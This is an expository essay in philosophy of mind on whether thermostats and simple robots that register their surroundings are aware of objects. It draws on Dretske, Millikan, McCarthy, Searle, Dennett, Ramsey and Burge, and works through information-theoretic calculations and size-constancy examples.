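# Whether a Thermostat or Robot That Registers Its Surroundings Experiences Objects

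## What the question asks

A thermostat contains a part that changes shape with the temperature of the room, which switches the heating on or off. A robot may contain thousands of states that vary in this way with walls, boxes and people. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether having such states amounts to being aware of anything. One middle position is that the device is aware of the things around it, but only in a primitive way, without understanding them as things. On this view, the machine has no thoughts or knowledge. How modest the view is depends on what "aware", "object" and "as" mean, and much of the disagreement comes from using each of these words in more than one sense.

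### How a thermostat works

Many household thermostats contain a bimetallic coil. Indiana Public Media's *How Does A Thermostat Work?* (2019) describes the coil as two long strips of metal, usually brass and steel, joined face to face and wound into a spiral. Brass expands more than steel when heated. Because the strips can't slide along each other, they bend, and the loose end of the coil moves.

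That loose end carries an electrical contact. When the room cools below the temperature on the dial (the set point), the moving contact touches a fixed one and closes a circuit, and the current opens the heater's gas valve. The room warms, the coil bends back, the contacts part and the heater stops. Turning the dial rotates the whole coil, which changes how far it must bend to bring the contacts together. Some models add a small magnet that holds the contacts closed until the room has warmed by several degrees; without it, the heater would switch on and off rapidly around the set point.

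The internal state between a thermostat's input and output is the curvature of its coil. The heater responds to the room's air only through a contact that moves with the coil, so anything that bends the coil can affect the heater. *In Defense of Representation* (Markman and Dietrich, 2000) gives the example of a match held under a thermostat, which makes the device behave as if the room were hot even when the room is below freezing.

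Markman and Dietrich, a psychologist and a philosopher, call a state of this sort a mediating state. They say that even researchers who want to drop talk of mental representation accept that such states exist. Their definition has four conditions. The first is an entity with changing internal states, some of which serve as goals. The second is an environment that also changes. Third, information must flow from the environment into the system and back out. Fourth, processes inside the system must use that information to reach its goals, though the system need not know that it has goals. A thermostat meets all four conditions. A sunburn fails the fourth because, although it carries information about time spent in the sun, nothing in the body uses it as a record of that time.

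### Two robots

A thermostat registers temperature, which is not an object, so a robot is a better candidate for awareness of objects. An avoiding robot, for example, has wheels and a ring of range sensors, each measuring the distance to the nearest surface in a fixed direction. A short reading on the left turns the robot to the right, and the shorter the reading, the sharper the turn. The program never works out where one obstacle ends and the next begins, because steering depends only on where the free space is. The robot therefore has many variables but no record of any particular object. If two boxes are pushed together, it steers as it would around one wide box. If one box is swapped for another of the same size and finish while the sensors point elsewhere, the robot's internal states are the same as they would have been without the swap.

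Engineers describe such machines as avoiding objects. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1985), the roboticist Rodney Brooks arranged a robot's behaviours in layers, with "avoid objects" at the bottom and "identify objects" five layers above it. The label "avoid objects" describes what a person sees when watching the robot, and it is not evidence that the layer sorts its surroundings into objects.

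The tracking robot opens a record for each thing it detects, with the thing's position, speed and size. When a ball rolls behind a sofa, the program keeps the record and continues to update the ball's expected position. If a ball comes out at the other end at about the expected time, the program adds the new readings to the old record instead of opening a new one.

Relating sensor readings to objects is hard because the readings do not arrive sorted by object. *The Apperception Engine* (Evans, 2022), which describes a computer program modelled on the philosopher Immanuel Kant's account of the mind, gives the example of a robot with a camera. If a yellow pixel lies to the left of a red one, the picture alone does not determine which surface is nearer. If the camera surveys the parts of a large house, the order of the snapshots does not determine whether they show the house at one moment or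 at several. Some process in the robot has to arrange what the camera records in space and time, and a robot that only avoids obstacles works without such a process.

### Registration, aboutness, felt experience and concepts

All three machines register their surroundings. "Register" here means only that an internal state varies reliably with something in the environment and helps drive behaviour.

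"Reliably" is weaker than "always". The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a stricter standard, on which an event *e* carries the information that a thing *s* has a property *P* only if Prob(*s* is *P* | *e*) = 1. The thermostat's coil fails this standard as a sign of a warm room, because a match can bend it when the room is cold. Markman and Dietrich require a probability of 1 only at the lowest level, for the conditions that set off the sensor, and accept less for judgements built on top. Applied to the thermostat, their view would make the bending a certain sign that something warmed the coil, but only a good sign that the room is warm.

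People often describe such devices as doing more than registering their surroundings. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* illustrates how behaviour is explained by beliefs and desires with a thermostat that "wants" the room warmer and "thinks" closing the switch will warm it (the quotation marks are in the original). The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) went further in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, holding that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine, if this is done conservatively. We can say that a device registers its surroundings without deciding whether he was right.

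A state has aboutness, which philosophers call intentionality, when it is directed at something and so can be right or wrong about it. Sacha Golob, in *What Do Animals See?*, a study of Kant's views on animal minds, gives the example of the word "Paris", which is more than marks or sounds because it refers to a city. A word refers because people use it to refer, and a thermostat reading may likewise be about the room only because people use it that way. Writers can easily go from saying that a state registers something to saying that it is about something without noticing the change. Markman and Dietrich say they offer no theory of how states come to have meaning, but a few pages later they write that the information in a mediating state "is always about something".

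A state is a felt experience if there is something it is like for the system to be in it, as there is something it is like to feel cold. Philosophers also call felt experience phenomenal consciousness, and David Chalmers was asking about it when he asked what it is like to be a thermostat.

A concept is a general capacity to think of things as being of some kind or having some property, and someone who has it can use it in many different thoughts and inferences. Someone with the concept of a door can think that this door is open, that the house needs another door, and that any door can let something through. Some philosophers reserve "concept" for an abstract ingredient of what a person thinks, and call the capacity "mastery" of the concept, but the rest of this report doesn't depend on which usage is chosen.

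### Two senses of "experience"

This literature also uses "experience" in senses other than the felt one. Hannah Ginsborg (2006), in *Kant and the Problem of Experience*, reports that the Kant scholar Lewis White Beck distinguished two uses of the word in Kant's writing. "Lockean" experience, named after the empiricist John Locke, is the raw material of sense impressions before the mind has interpreted it, while "Kantian" experience is knowledge of objects.

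Evans reads the second use, experience in Kant's sense, as an everyday condition of waking life. It is unified, in that a person has one experience at a time however many stimuli reach her. It is made up of distinct objects with distinct properties. It combines concepts with representations of particular things, and it can be mistaken, which is why Beck's word "knowledge" is a little too strong for it. Below, "ordered experience" means experience in this sense.

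Ordered experience and felt experience could each occur without the other. A newborn might feel a great deal without having an ordered world of things. The reverse might be true of a program written by Evans, who defines experience as the unified combination of representations and designed the program to combine them. He calls the result "conscious", but the conditions the program has to meet concern how representations connect with one another and do not include feeling. If the program meets them all, it has experience by his definition, but whether it feels anything is still an open question. The same question is open for the tracking robot, which has only a small part of this order.

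### Two senses of "as"

To see a thing "as" something can mean recognising what kind of thing it is. Kant discussed an ox in its stall. The ox sees the door clearly, would behave differently in a stall without one, and may grow restless because of what doors have led to in the past. On Golob's reading, the ox still does not see the door as a door. To do that, it would have to recognise being a door as a general feature that other things can share, and grasp what follows from having it. Ginsborg describes a more minimal possibility, which some interpreters find in Kant, that the senses might present a green cube to someone without presenting it as green or as a cube.

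The other sense of "as" concerns whether the subject takes what it sees to be a lasting thing at all. Golob's example is an animal watching a salmon drift downstream. The animal follows the fish's path and reacts when it wriggles left or right. He holds that the animal does this without any sophisticated representation of the salmon as one enduring object.

Tracking an object as one lasting thing and recognising what kind of thing it is are separate achievements. A walker in fog may see a dark shape, walk around it and be sure that it is one solid thing that was there before she came, with no idea what it is. A machine that sorts fruit by colour on a conveyor belt assigns each image to a class without linking the apple in one image to the same apple in the next. This is only a crude form of recognition, and not recognition of kinds in Golob's full sense, because the machine infers nothing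 from the label.

The phrase "without understanding them as objects" uses "as" in the second sense. The question is whether a system could be aware of a thing with no grasp of it as one particular thing that persists when out of sight and may differ from how it looks. It is not about whether a thermostat can tell a radiator from a bookcase. Brian Cantwell Smith likewise asks what it takes to register an object as an object, though he uses "register" in a much richer sense than the one here, to mean finding the world intelligible.

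### The argument and its second step

The argument for the middle position runs as follows.

1. The system has an internal state that some item around it causes, and this state causes the system's behaviour towards the item.
2. To have such a state is to be aware of the item.
3. The system has no concept of an object.
4. So the system is aware of objects without understanding them as objects.

An engineer could check step 1. It is clearly true of both robots, and it is true of the thermostat if the air in a room counts as an "item". Step 3 is easy to accept for the thermostat and the avoiding robot. It is less obvious for the tracking robot, which keeps records of things it can no longer detect.

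If "the system is aware of an object" means only that an object exists and the system registers it, the conclusion is true but uninteresting, because step 4 just restates step 1. The observer has picked out the box and called it an object. The conclusion becomes interesting when it describes how things are for the system, but then it depends heavily on step 2, which combines four claims.

One condition for experiencing an object is that the internal state is about that object. Registering the object may not be enough for this. How far a thermostat's coil bends depends on the temperature of the room, but also on the coil's own temperature and on any match held nearby. Something must make the coil's state about the room's temperature, and therefore wrong when a match heats the coil.

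The state must also be about a thing, not just a quantity. Even if the curvature is about warmth, warmth is a quantity. It has no edges, cannot be counted, and cannot go behind a sofa and come out again. The avoiding robot's readings are also quantities, because they are distances in given directions, even when there is a box at that distance. Only the tracking robot has states that it assigns to one box and not to another exactly like it.

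The awareness also has to be felt, because the argument is supposed to show that the system experiences objects. A tracking robot could satisfy both of the preceding claims even if there is nothing it is like to be one. Step 2 is unobjectionable if it uses "aware" in the weak sense in which a burglar alarm is aware of a burglar, but awareness in that sense need not involve experience.

The remaining claim is that awareness needs no concepts; otherwise steps 2 and 3 could not both be true of the same system. Philosophers discuss this as nonconceptual content, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) explains as representing the world in a certain way without having the concepts needed to state what one represents. Opponents argue that a description of what someone perceives must be faithful to how that person apprehends the world, and that how she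 apprehends it depends on her concepts. Defenders accept the first premise and reject the second. Ginsborg reads Kant as siding with the opponents and holding that the understanding is at work in the perception that presents the green cube, not only in the later judgement that a green cube is there.

The four claims constrain one another, though settling one does not settle the rest. The philosopher Gareth Evans (not the Richard Evans of the Apperception Engine) brought the notion of nonconceptual content into analytic philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that perceptual information starts out nonconceptual and unconscious, and becomes conscious only when it feeds into a system that thinks and applies concepts. If he was right, a machine without concepts might have states about things in its surroundings but could not consciously experience them. The middle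 position would then fail even for a machine that had registration, aboutness and nonconceptual content.

The claim about feeling also links the question to ethics. Many moral philosophers hold that a being has moral status, meaning that its treatment matters for its own sake, if it can have felt experience, and above all if it can suffer. On that view, a thermostat would be a candidate for moral status if registration were enough for felt experience, while some animals and very young infants might be excluded if felt experience required concepts.

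## When an internal state is about something outside the system

A state that is about something can be wrong about it. Registration alone doesn't make error possible, since a thermostat's coil just bends when something warms it. Philosophers who want to explain aboutness in physical terms have often started with the communications engineer's concept of information, in which one event carries information about another if knowing the first reduces uncertainty about the second.

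### How much information the contact carries

Suppose a room is cold half the time, and the thermostat's contact is in the wrong position 10 per cent of the time, whether the room is cold or warm. A person who can't see the contact has 1 bit of uncertainty about the room, as she would about the toss of a fair coin. If she then sees that the contact is closed, she should give a probability of 0.9 to the room's being cold. Her remaining uncertainty is

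−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9) − (0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bit,

and it is the same if she finds the contact open. So the contact carries about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bit about whether the room is cold.

This number doesn't depend on whether the contact is usually right. If a fitter wires the contact backwards, so that it is wrong 90 per cent of the time, the calculation still gives 0.53 bit, because someone who knew about the wiring could learn just as much from the contact. We classify its readings as right or wrong ourselves, and the calculation doesn't use that classification.

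Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, wanted information to have a content as well as an amount. A signal's content is what a sentence describing the condition at the source on which the signal depends by law would express. His strict test, mentioned earlier, is that the signal must make the fact certain. *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske's Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, from The Informational Turn, gives the full definition, which also allows for what the receiver already knows. The signal and that knowledge together must make the fact certain, and the knowledge alone must not.

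In the example, the probability that the room is cold when the contact is closed is 0.9. The closed contact therefore carries no information *that* the room is cold, even though it carries 0.53 bit about *whether* it is. For an engineer who has already ruled out every fault and every stray source of heat, the closed contact does carry the information that the room is cold, because it makes a cold room certain.

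Dretske was so strict partly because he thought information should survive being passed along. Suppose the contact indicates whether the room is cold with 90 per cent reliability, and a lamp in the hall indicates whether the contact is closed with the same reliability. If 90 per cent were enough, the contact would carry the information that the room is cold, and the lamp would carry the information that the contact is closed. But the lamp would correctly indicate whether the room is cold only 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), which is too low for it to carry that information.

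In *Probability and information*, the philosopher of science Patrick Suppes called the requirement of probability 1 a mistake, though not one fatal to Dretske's general plan. Scarantino offers a replacement based on changes in probability. On such an account, the closed contact can carry information about cold just by raising the probability of cold from 0.5 to 0.9.

Relaxing the definition still doesn't allow for error. On the strict version, a closed contact carries the information that the room is cold only if the room is cold, so the information can't be false. On the relaxed version, the contact's closing raises the probability of cold by the same amount whether the room is cold or warm, so it isn't a mistake in either case.

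### The room, the air or the coil

Even if a thermostat's state could be in error, it would be unclear what the error was about. The room warms the air beside the thermostat, and that air warms the coil. All three temperatures ordinarily rise and fall together, so the coil's curvature varies with each of them. When they don't, the curvature varies with the coil's own temperature. If a state were about whatever it varied with most closely, the thermostat's state would therefore be about the temperature of its own coil, which is part of the thermostat.

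What a control's state is about can matter in practice. McCarthy's 1983 notes quote an electric blanket's instructions, which warn that a control on a cold window sill will "think" the entire room is cold and overheat the bed. One could equally say that the control was right about the air on the sill and its owner had put it in the wrong place.

McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, imagined telling a child that a candle held under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot", so that it turns off the furnace. The child will understand this. But if the thermostat's state is about its coil, there is no error, because the coil did get hot and bent as a hot coil should. Only a damaged coil could produce an error. Someone could also say that the state is about "a warm room or a nearby candle", in which case the candle makes it true. One can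 remove any apparent error this way, by adding its cause to the content with an "or". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

### The answer from function

Dretske later answered that a state is about what it has the *function* of indicating. *Dretske on naturalizing the mind* gives the example of a state that is supposed to indicate that it's dark, whose content is therefore "it's dark". Things keep their functions when they fail. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, and a thermostat's coil above a candle still has the function of indicating the temperature of the room. On this account, the thermostat misrepresents the room's temperature. Its state isn't about the coil's own temperature, because its owners don't care how hot the coil is.

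Functions don't always come from designers. Dretske's best-known example, described in Feser (2010), is a bacterium with an internal magnet. In the northern hemisphere these bacteria swim towards magnetic north. The Earth's field slopes downwards there, so they swim deeper, away from the oxygen-rich surface water they can't live in. If the function of the magnetic sense is to lead them to oxygen-free water, its state means that oxygen-free water lies in that direction. It still means this when someone holds a bar magnet nearby and the bacterium swims the wrong way.

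That conclusion depends on which function we assign to the bacterium's magnet. A biologist could also say that its function is to line up with the local magnetic field, and that swimming along the field usually leads to safe water. Since the bar magnet produces the local field here, the magnetic sense works correctly on this description and the bacterium is just unlucky. Appealing to function therefore leaves us with the same problem as the choice between the coil and the room, because we now have to choose between functions.

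Ruth Millikan decides what a state is about by looking at what uses it. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau explains her approach with monkeys that give different alarm calls for different predators. A leopard alarm makes the other monkeys run into the trees, an eagle alarm makes them look up, and a snake alarm makes them look down. Millikan calls the signalling monkey the producer and the responding monkey the consumer. A call is true when the response to it would help the consumer survive. Running into the trees helps if there is a leopard, so the leopard alarm is about a leopard and not, say, a spotted pattern.

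For the bacterium, the consumer is the part that propels it. Swimming in that direction helps only if there is oxygen-free water there, so the state is about oxygen-free water. For the thermostat, the consumer is the heater. Running the heater is useful if the room is cold, whatever the coil's temperature, so the closed contact is about the room.

This may go too far in the other direction. People heat rooms because they feel cold, so one could argue that the heater serves its purpose only when somebody at home is cold. Closing the contact in an empty house would then be an error, even at 5 degrees. We can settle this for a thermostat by reading the manual or asking the owner, but we can't do the same for a bacterium.

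The function of a sense also may not be to provide information about the outside world. *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function* (Springle 2019) discusses Kathleen Akins's argument about the human sense of temperature. If that sense were for measuring temperature, a slight rise in temperature should change its response only slightly, but often it doesn't work this way. Akins concluded that most senses register how the body is being affected. If she is right, a skin receptor may be working well even when its response exaggerates the cold.

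Dretske saw that biological need couldn't supply content for every state, so he turned to learning. When an animal learns to use an internal state because of what it indicates, the state acquires a function in that animal's own life. Jerry Fodor objected that this requires a sharp end to the learning period, and nothing marks one. Before that point, a response to the wrong thing helps settle what the state means, and after it, the same response is an error. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, also argues that learning fails to secure the possibility of misrepresentation. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's combination of correlation and function does not produce representation, though he thinks parts of the failure point towards a better theory.

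These objections count against the theory as a full account of meaning, but not against the more limited claim that error requires a standard and that function is one source of that standard.

### Whether the thermostat's aboutness is only derived

The thermostat and the bacterium seem alike because each has a state that serves a function and can be wrong. They differ in where that function comes from, since people gave the thermostat its function and can change it.

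Dennett illustrates this with the coin checker in an American vending machine. It enters a certain state when someone inserts a US quarter, and also when someone inserts a metal slug of the right size and weight. The state is correct when the object is a quarter and mistaken when it is a slug. For some years the US Mint struck Panamanian quarter-balboas from the same stock as quarters, so they put the machine in the same state too. If a company moves the machine to Panama to collect quarter-balboas, the state becomes correct when the coin is a quarter-balboa and mistaken when it is a quarter, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

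The thermostat's aboutness is derived, because its state is about the room only as long as people use the thermostat to control the room. But once the owner has decided what the thermostat's contact is for, whether the contact is in error at noon depends on how warm the room is then, not on anyone's opinion.

The bacterium's function doesn't depend on what any user or designer thinks, so its aboutness is original by the definition used here. According to *Robot Intentionality IV*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, Dretske held that even a compass is about magnetic north in a thin way, because north causes the needle to point as it does. On that view, the coil would also have a little original aboutness. But the needle can't be wrong about whatever is causing it to point, so it is better described as carrying information.

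Dennett rejects the contrast between real and derived aboutness. He imagines a robot that someone builds to protect her body while she hibernates for four centuries. It would have to find its own energy, make plans and bargain with other robots. If artefacts have only derived aboutness, then so do the robot's plans. But natural selection built human beings too, and on a popular view it built them as vehicles for preserving genes. So either our own thoughts also have only derived aboutness, or being built for a purpose doesn't count against having real aboutness.

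The argument is a good reply to anyone whose only objection is that the thermostat is an artefact. It doesn't show that the thermostat and the bacterium are the same, because natural selection has no intentions and genes don't interpret anything. Dennett does show that functions without an interpreter may be vague. When two descriptions of a function fit the evolutionary history equally well, he thinks there is no further fact about which is right. The bacterium's magnet may be such a case.

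Learning might also give a machine functions that its designers did not assign. In correspondence with Dennett, Dretske allowed that an artefact could acquire original aboutness this way, though it could not have it when it was first built. Having a function is not enough alone to establish whether a machine could have purposes *for itself*.

### Three or four beliefs

If the closed contact can be mistaken about the room, the thermostat might be said to have a mistaken belief. McCarthy ascribed beliefs to a thermostat that turns the heat on one degree below the set temperature and off one degree above it. He gave it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK.

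He ascribed no other beliefs to the thermostat. It has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and it has no beliefs about its own beliefs. It also doesn't understand the concept "too cold". He wrote that the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language, not the thermostat's.

McCarthy admitted that we can understand thermostats without ascribing beliefs to them, and that he was partly trying to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. He claimed that ascribing a belief is legitimate when it expresses something we know about the machine. A good set of ascriptions should be consistent, change sensibly with new observations, make the machine's behaviour reasonable given its goal, and contain no more beliefs than necessary. There is no reason to ascribe beliefs to stones, because they don't do anything that needs explaining.

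He saw some practical value in it, too. Thermostats measure temperature by different mechanisms, but the same three beliefs fit all of them. And when the upstairs of his own house overheated, he could ask whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was too cold. The cause turned out to be a stuck valve, and neither thermostat was mistaken.

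Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, found the idea that a thermostat has beliefs absurd. He asked readers to consider what it would take for "that hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs. Real beliefs, he argued, have content and conditions that would satisfy them, and they can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. We say only metaphorically that a thermostat "perceives" changes in temperature, because our tools are extensions of our purposes. If this were literally true, minds would be everywhere, and a science of the mind could no longer explain what distinguishes minds from livers.

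The first part of Searle's list is easier to satisfy than he suggests. On the function account, the closed contact has a content (the room is cold) and a condition that would make it correct, even if people supplied both. It couldn't be anxious or superstitious, but that shows that it lacks most of what human beliefs have, as McCarthy had already said. Searle offered no argument for the central point, that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't. He said outright that he was simply asserting it.

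In Searle's famous Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols and produces good answers to questions he doesn't understand. Searle then put the room inside a robot. Some of the symbols now come from a television camera, and some of the symbols the man hands out move the robot's arms and legs. The man still knows only the rules, so Searle concluded that the robot has no intentional states and moves about as a result of its wiring and program.

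Searle's argument is a problem for anyone who thinks that adding cameras and motors automatically turns symbols into thoughts. It is less of a problem for the function account, which doesn't require any part of the system to know what the symbols stand for. The thermostat's heater, for example, doesn't know what the contact means. The argument shows only that the man doesn't have access to what the robot's states are about. To conclude that the states are about nothing, one must also accept Searle's further claim that if the man doesn't understand, neither does anything he is part of. His critics reject that claim.

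McCarthy replied that Searle had misunderstood him. He did not think that telephones and light switches have beliefs. He compared the thermostat to 0 and 1, which belong in the number system even though nobody would need a number system just to handle them.

### Dennett's enriched thermostat

Dennett, in *True Believers*, agrees with McCarthy that thermostats are worth including among things with beliefs, but he thinks we should first attribute less to them. A thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Its inner workings support only something like "the A is too F, so do K". Someone could attach the same control mechanism to a different sensor and have it regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so what its state is about depends on a couple of wires.

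He then gives the thermostat an eye that can pick out people huddled and shivering, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. He also gives it some geography, so it can work out that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. On the output side, it now chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping.

Each addition rules out some of the other jobs the device could do. It could no longer run a train, for example, because a train has no shivering occupants to look at and no weather stripping. As the connections multiply, fewer interpretations of its internal states fit, until in practice (though never in principle) only one is left. At that point, Dennett says, the device has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. In his view, the representations become more demanding by degrees, with no "magic moment"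 along the way.

The extra connections narrow down what kind of thing the states are about, but not which particular one. The device would work equally well with a perfect copy of the boiler in a perfect copy of the house. Its states are about this boiler because it is attached to this boiler. Dennett thinks the same is true of people, whose beliefs are about the boiler in their own cellar, not its double on a distant duplicate of the Earth.

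Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer reliably predicts what it does. Robert Nozick objected that Martians might be clever enough to predict human beings by physics alone, as engineers predict thermostats. If so, whether humans have beliefs would seem to depend on who is observing them. Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. A stockbroker could order 500 shares through countless different sequences of finger movements, and the market would respond to all of them in the same way. A physical description of each sequence would leave out what they have in common, which is that they all place the same order.

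McCarthy thought Dennett's standard was still too strict. He doubted that a machine must have goals before we can ascribe beliefs to it, and in his 1979 notes he compared the standard to starting the number system at 2 in order to convince sceptics that numbers are useful.

The stockbroker example also raises a problem for the plain thermostat. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, holds that explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires is worthwhile when it brings together cases that share no mechanical explanation. An animal gets food in many ways, in response to many different cues, but in each case it wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A plain thermostat has only one cue and one response, and the bending of its coil explains every case.

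### What the word "representation" adds

William Ramsey turned this worry into a general challenge in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). Applied to the coil, the challenge is to say what calling its state a *representation* of the room explains that calling it a causal switch doesn't. The position of a light switch varies reliably with whether somebody has pressed it, and it turns on the lamp, but we can explain how the switch works without saying that its position represents the press.

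Dretske would reply that the coil is there because of what it indicates. The engineer connected it to the heater because its shape depends on the room's temperature. This is true, but it only explains the engineer's choice. Engineers choose every switch because it responds to the right thing, and once installed, the coil works like any other switch.

McCarthy's generalisation covers thermostats with different mechanisms, but so does "the switch closes when the room is colder than the set temperature", which doesn't mention beliefs or representations. Talk of error doesn't help much either. Saying that the candle misled the thermostat usefully tells the owner that the device has failed at its job, but the candle's heat already explains why the heater stopped.

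Lockery and Stich (1989) warn against measuring every kind of representation by the human kind, since quite different notions may each help explain animal behavior. The warning is fair, and a thin notion may be useful for simple animals. But it still has to explain something, and it is hard to find anything it explains in the thermostat. Tyler Burge reaches a similar verdict for a different reason, since he regards accuracy conditions for states like the coil's as trivial.

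When the ball is behind the sofa, no light from it reaches the tracking robot, so the ball is not directly controlling the robot's record of its position at that moment. The robot still turns its camera to the far end of the sofa, because the record gives the ball's expected position. This works because the record changes in step with the ball's actual path. If the ball has stopped halfway, the robot looks in the wrong place, finds nothing and corrects the record. An engineer can describe all this as a series of electrical events, but to explain why the robot succeeds or fails, she has to compare the record with the ball it stands for.

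### The three machines

None of these philosophers discussed these exact robots, so most of the entries for the robots below extend what they wrote about other cases.

| Account | Thermostat | Avoiding robot | Tracking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information (Dretske's strict test) | Information about the coil; none that the room is cold unless the receiver can rule out other causes | Information about the signals returning to the sensors; about surfaces only if nothing else could return them | Information about present readings; none that this is the same ball |
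| Function (later Dretske, Millikan) | About the room; wrong when a candle heats it; derived | About free space; wrong if it misses a glass door; derived | About one ball; wrong if someone swaps it; derived, unless learning gave the record its function |
| McCarthy | Three beliefs and a goal | Beliefs about which way is clear | Beliefs about where particular things are |
| Searle | No beliefs, except as a metaphor | The same | The same |
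| Dennett | A minimal representation, which would suit many other jobs | A somewhat more demanding one | More demanding again, with no sharp line between them |
| Ramsey's challenge | A causal switch | A bank of causal switches | A good candidate for a representation |

On the function account, even the avoiding robot has a state that is, in a sense, about something outside it. Suppose the robot's laser passes through a glass door and the robot drives into it. The state that steered the motors was wrong, because it was suited to a clear path and the path was blocked. It was wrong about the space ahead, but nothing in the robot was wrong about the door, since steering around a window, a fish tank or a row of bottles would have required exactly the same state.

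With the tracking robot, it matters which object is there. Suppose somebody behind the sofa catches the ball and rolls out another just like it. Every reading fits the old record, so the robot continues it. By Dretske's strict test, the readings never carried the information that this was the same ball, since a different one could have caused them. By the function account, the record's function is to follow a single ball, so it now contains a mistake that the avoiding robot couldn't make. The tracking robot can't detect this mistake.

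## From registering a quantity to perceiving a thing

The function account allows a thermostat, a bacterium and a tracking robot all to be wrong about something. The philosopher Tyler Burge, who regards accuracy conditions for the coil as trivial, thinks this account attributes error too readily. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he argues that perceptions are the simplest states that scientists can't explain without asking whether the states are accurate. On his view, many animals perceive things without language or concepts. A robot that could do the same would be in touch with its surroundings in a stronger sense than a thermostat is, without needing a concept of an object.

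### Accuracy that explains something

*Tradução do original “Origins of Perception”* (Barcellos, 2026) is a Portuguese translation of a lecture in which Burge sets out his distinction. Burge calls a state "information registration" if it varies statistically with something else. That thing may cause the state, and the state may have the biological function of varying with it. His examples include a plant's sensitivity to light, a paramecium's sensitivity to chemicals and a water pump's sensitivity to the level of the liquid. The thermostat's coil clearly registers information in this sense too.

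We could call any of these states accurate or inaccurate. We could also say that an organism's DNA represents its body more or less accurately, or that a planet's position represents its normal orbit, but this would not improve any explanation of the planet's motion. Burge's test for genuine representation is whether accuracy helps the relevant science explain the state. He thinks it does not help in the study of plants and paramecia. The psychology of vision, by contrast, tries to explain how people see what is in front of them and when they suffer illusions, and both questions require distinguishing accurate from inaccurate seeing.

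This gives Burge an answer to Ramsey's challenge, at least for vision. The word "representation" is justified because accuracy and error are part of what vision scientists are trying to explain.

### Accuracy and biological success

Function theorists also distinguish success from failure, but Burge denies that perceptual error is a kind of malfunction, because biological success is a practical matter of surviving and reproducing, and accuracy isn't. In an interview, *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014), he says that the job of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done".

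Suppose a vole loses one unit of food by running for cover, and the equivalent of a hundred by staying put when a hawk is overhead. The vole does better to run whenever the chance of a hawk is above 1 in 100. Even if an alarm set off by every passing shadow is false fifty times for each time it is true, the vole still gains by running each time. Adams and Maher point out in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* that a fast and inaccurate sensory system is often better for an animal than a slow and accurate one.

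A function theorist can reasonably reply that the alarm exists to get voles away from hawks, so an alarm set off by a pigeon is still false, even if running every time is a good policy for the vole. Both sides can accept what the example shows, which is that the accuracy of a single state is different from the usefulness of a habit. Burge needs more than this to show that accuracy does not depend on function, and he relies on vision science for it. He thinks explaining how a state comes to be accurate, given the light that reached the eye, is a different task from explaining what the state contributes to survival.

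### One angle, many chairs

The light that reaches an eye or a camera doesn't settle what it came from. The angle that a chair fills in a camera's view depends on both its width and its distance:

angle = 2 × arctan(width ÷ (2 × distance)).

A chair 0.5 m wide fills about 14 degrees of the visual field from 2 m away and about 7 degrees from 4 m. But a toy chair 0.25 m wide also fills about 14 degrees from 1 m, and so does a bench 1 m wide from 4 m. Psychologists call this the underdetermination problem. Burge regards it as the central problem of their science, because a visual system has only the effect of light on the retina to start from.

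The same problem arises for shades of grey. White paper that reflects 90 per cent of a dim light sends the eye as much light as a dark card that reflects 9 per cent of a light ten times as strong. In *Burge’s Defense of Perceptual Content*, Ganson, Bronner and Kerr describe a theory by the psychologist Alan Gilchrist and his colleagues of how people still see particular shades. On this theory, the visual system treats whatever sends the most light as white and judges other shades relative to it. The rule works well if something white is in view. If the lightest thing in view is grey, the rule makes it look white. Gilchrist and his colleagues use the same rule to explain a wide range of other illusions.

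Burge calls rules of this kind formation principles. Nobody consults them, and he holds that the visual system follows them without containing a statement of them, just as the planets follow Kepler's laws. He therefore argues that philosophers over-intellectualise perception when they claim that the perceiver applies these principles.

### Recovering the width of the chair

A robot might be programmed to stop whenever something fills more than 10 degrees of its camera's view. It could stop for a chair at 2 m but not at 4 m, and also for a toy chair at 1 m. Its internal state varies with that angle, so it registers the stimulation at its camera.

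A better robot also has a value for the distance, and calculates

width = 2 × distance × tan(angle ÷ 2).

With the chair at 2 m, this gives 2 × 2 × tan(7.1°) ≈ 0.5 m. At 4 m, it gives 2 × 4 × tan(3.6°) ≈ 0.5 m. The calculated width stays the same even though the angle has halved. Psychologists call this size constancy, and there are similar constancies for shape, colour and loudness. Burge is confident that a system with perceptual constancies perceives, and he thinks, a little more tentatively, that a system without them doesn't.

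According to a summary by the philosopher Peter Schulte, which Adams and Maher quote, scientists at first thought that cells responding to small dark spots on a frog's retina were almost solely responsible for its snapping at flies. Later work showed that frogs usually ignore a small spot if a large, distant object causes it, but snap at a large spot if something small and very near causes it. To predict what the frog will do, a biologist therefore has to know the size of the object as well as the size of the spot.

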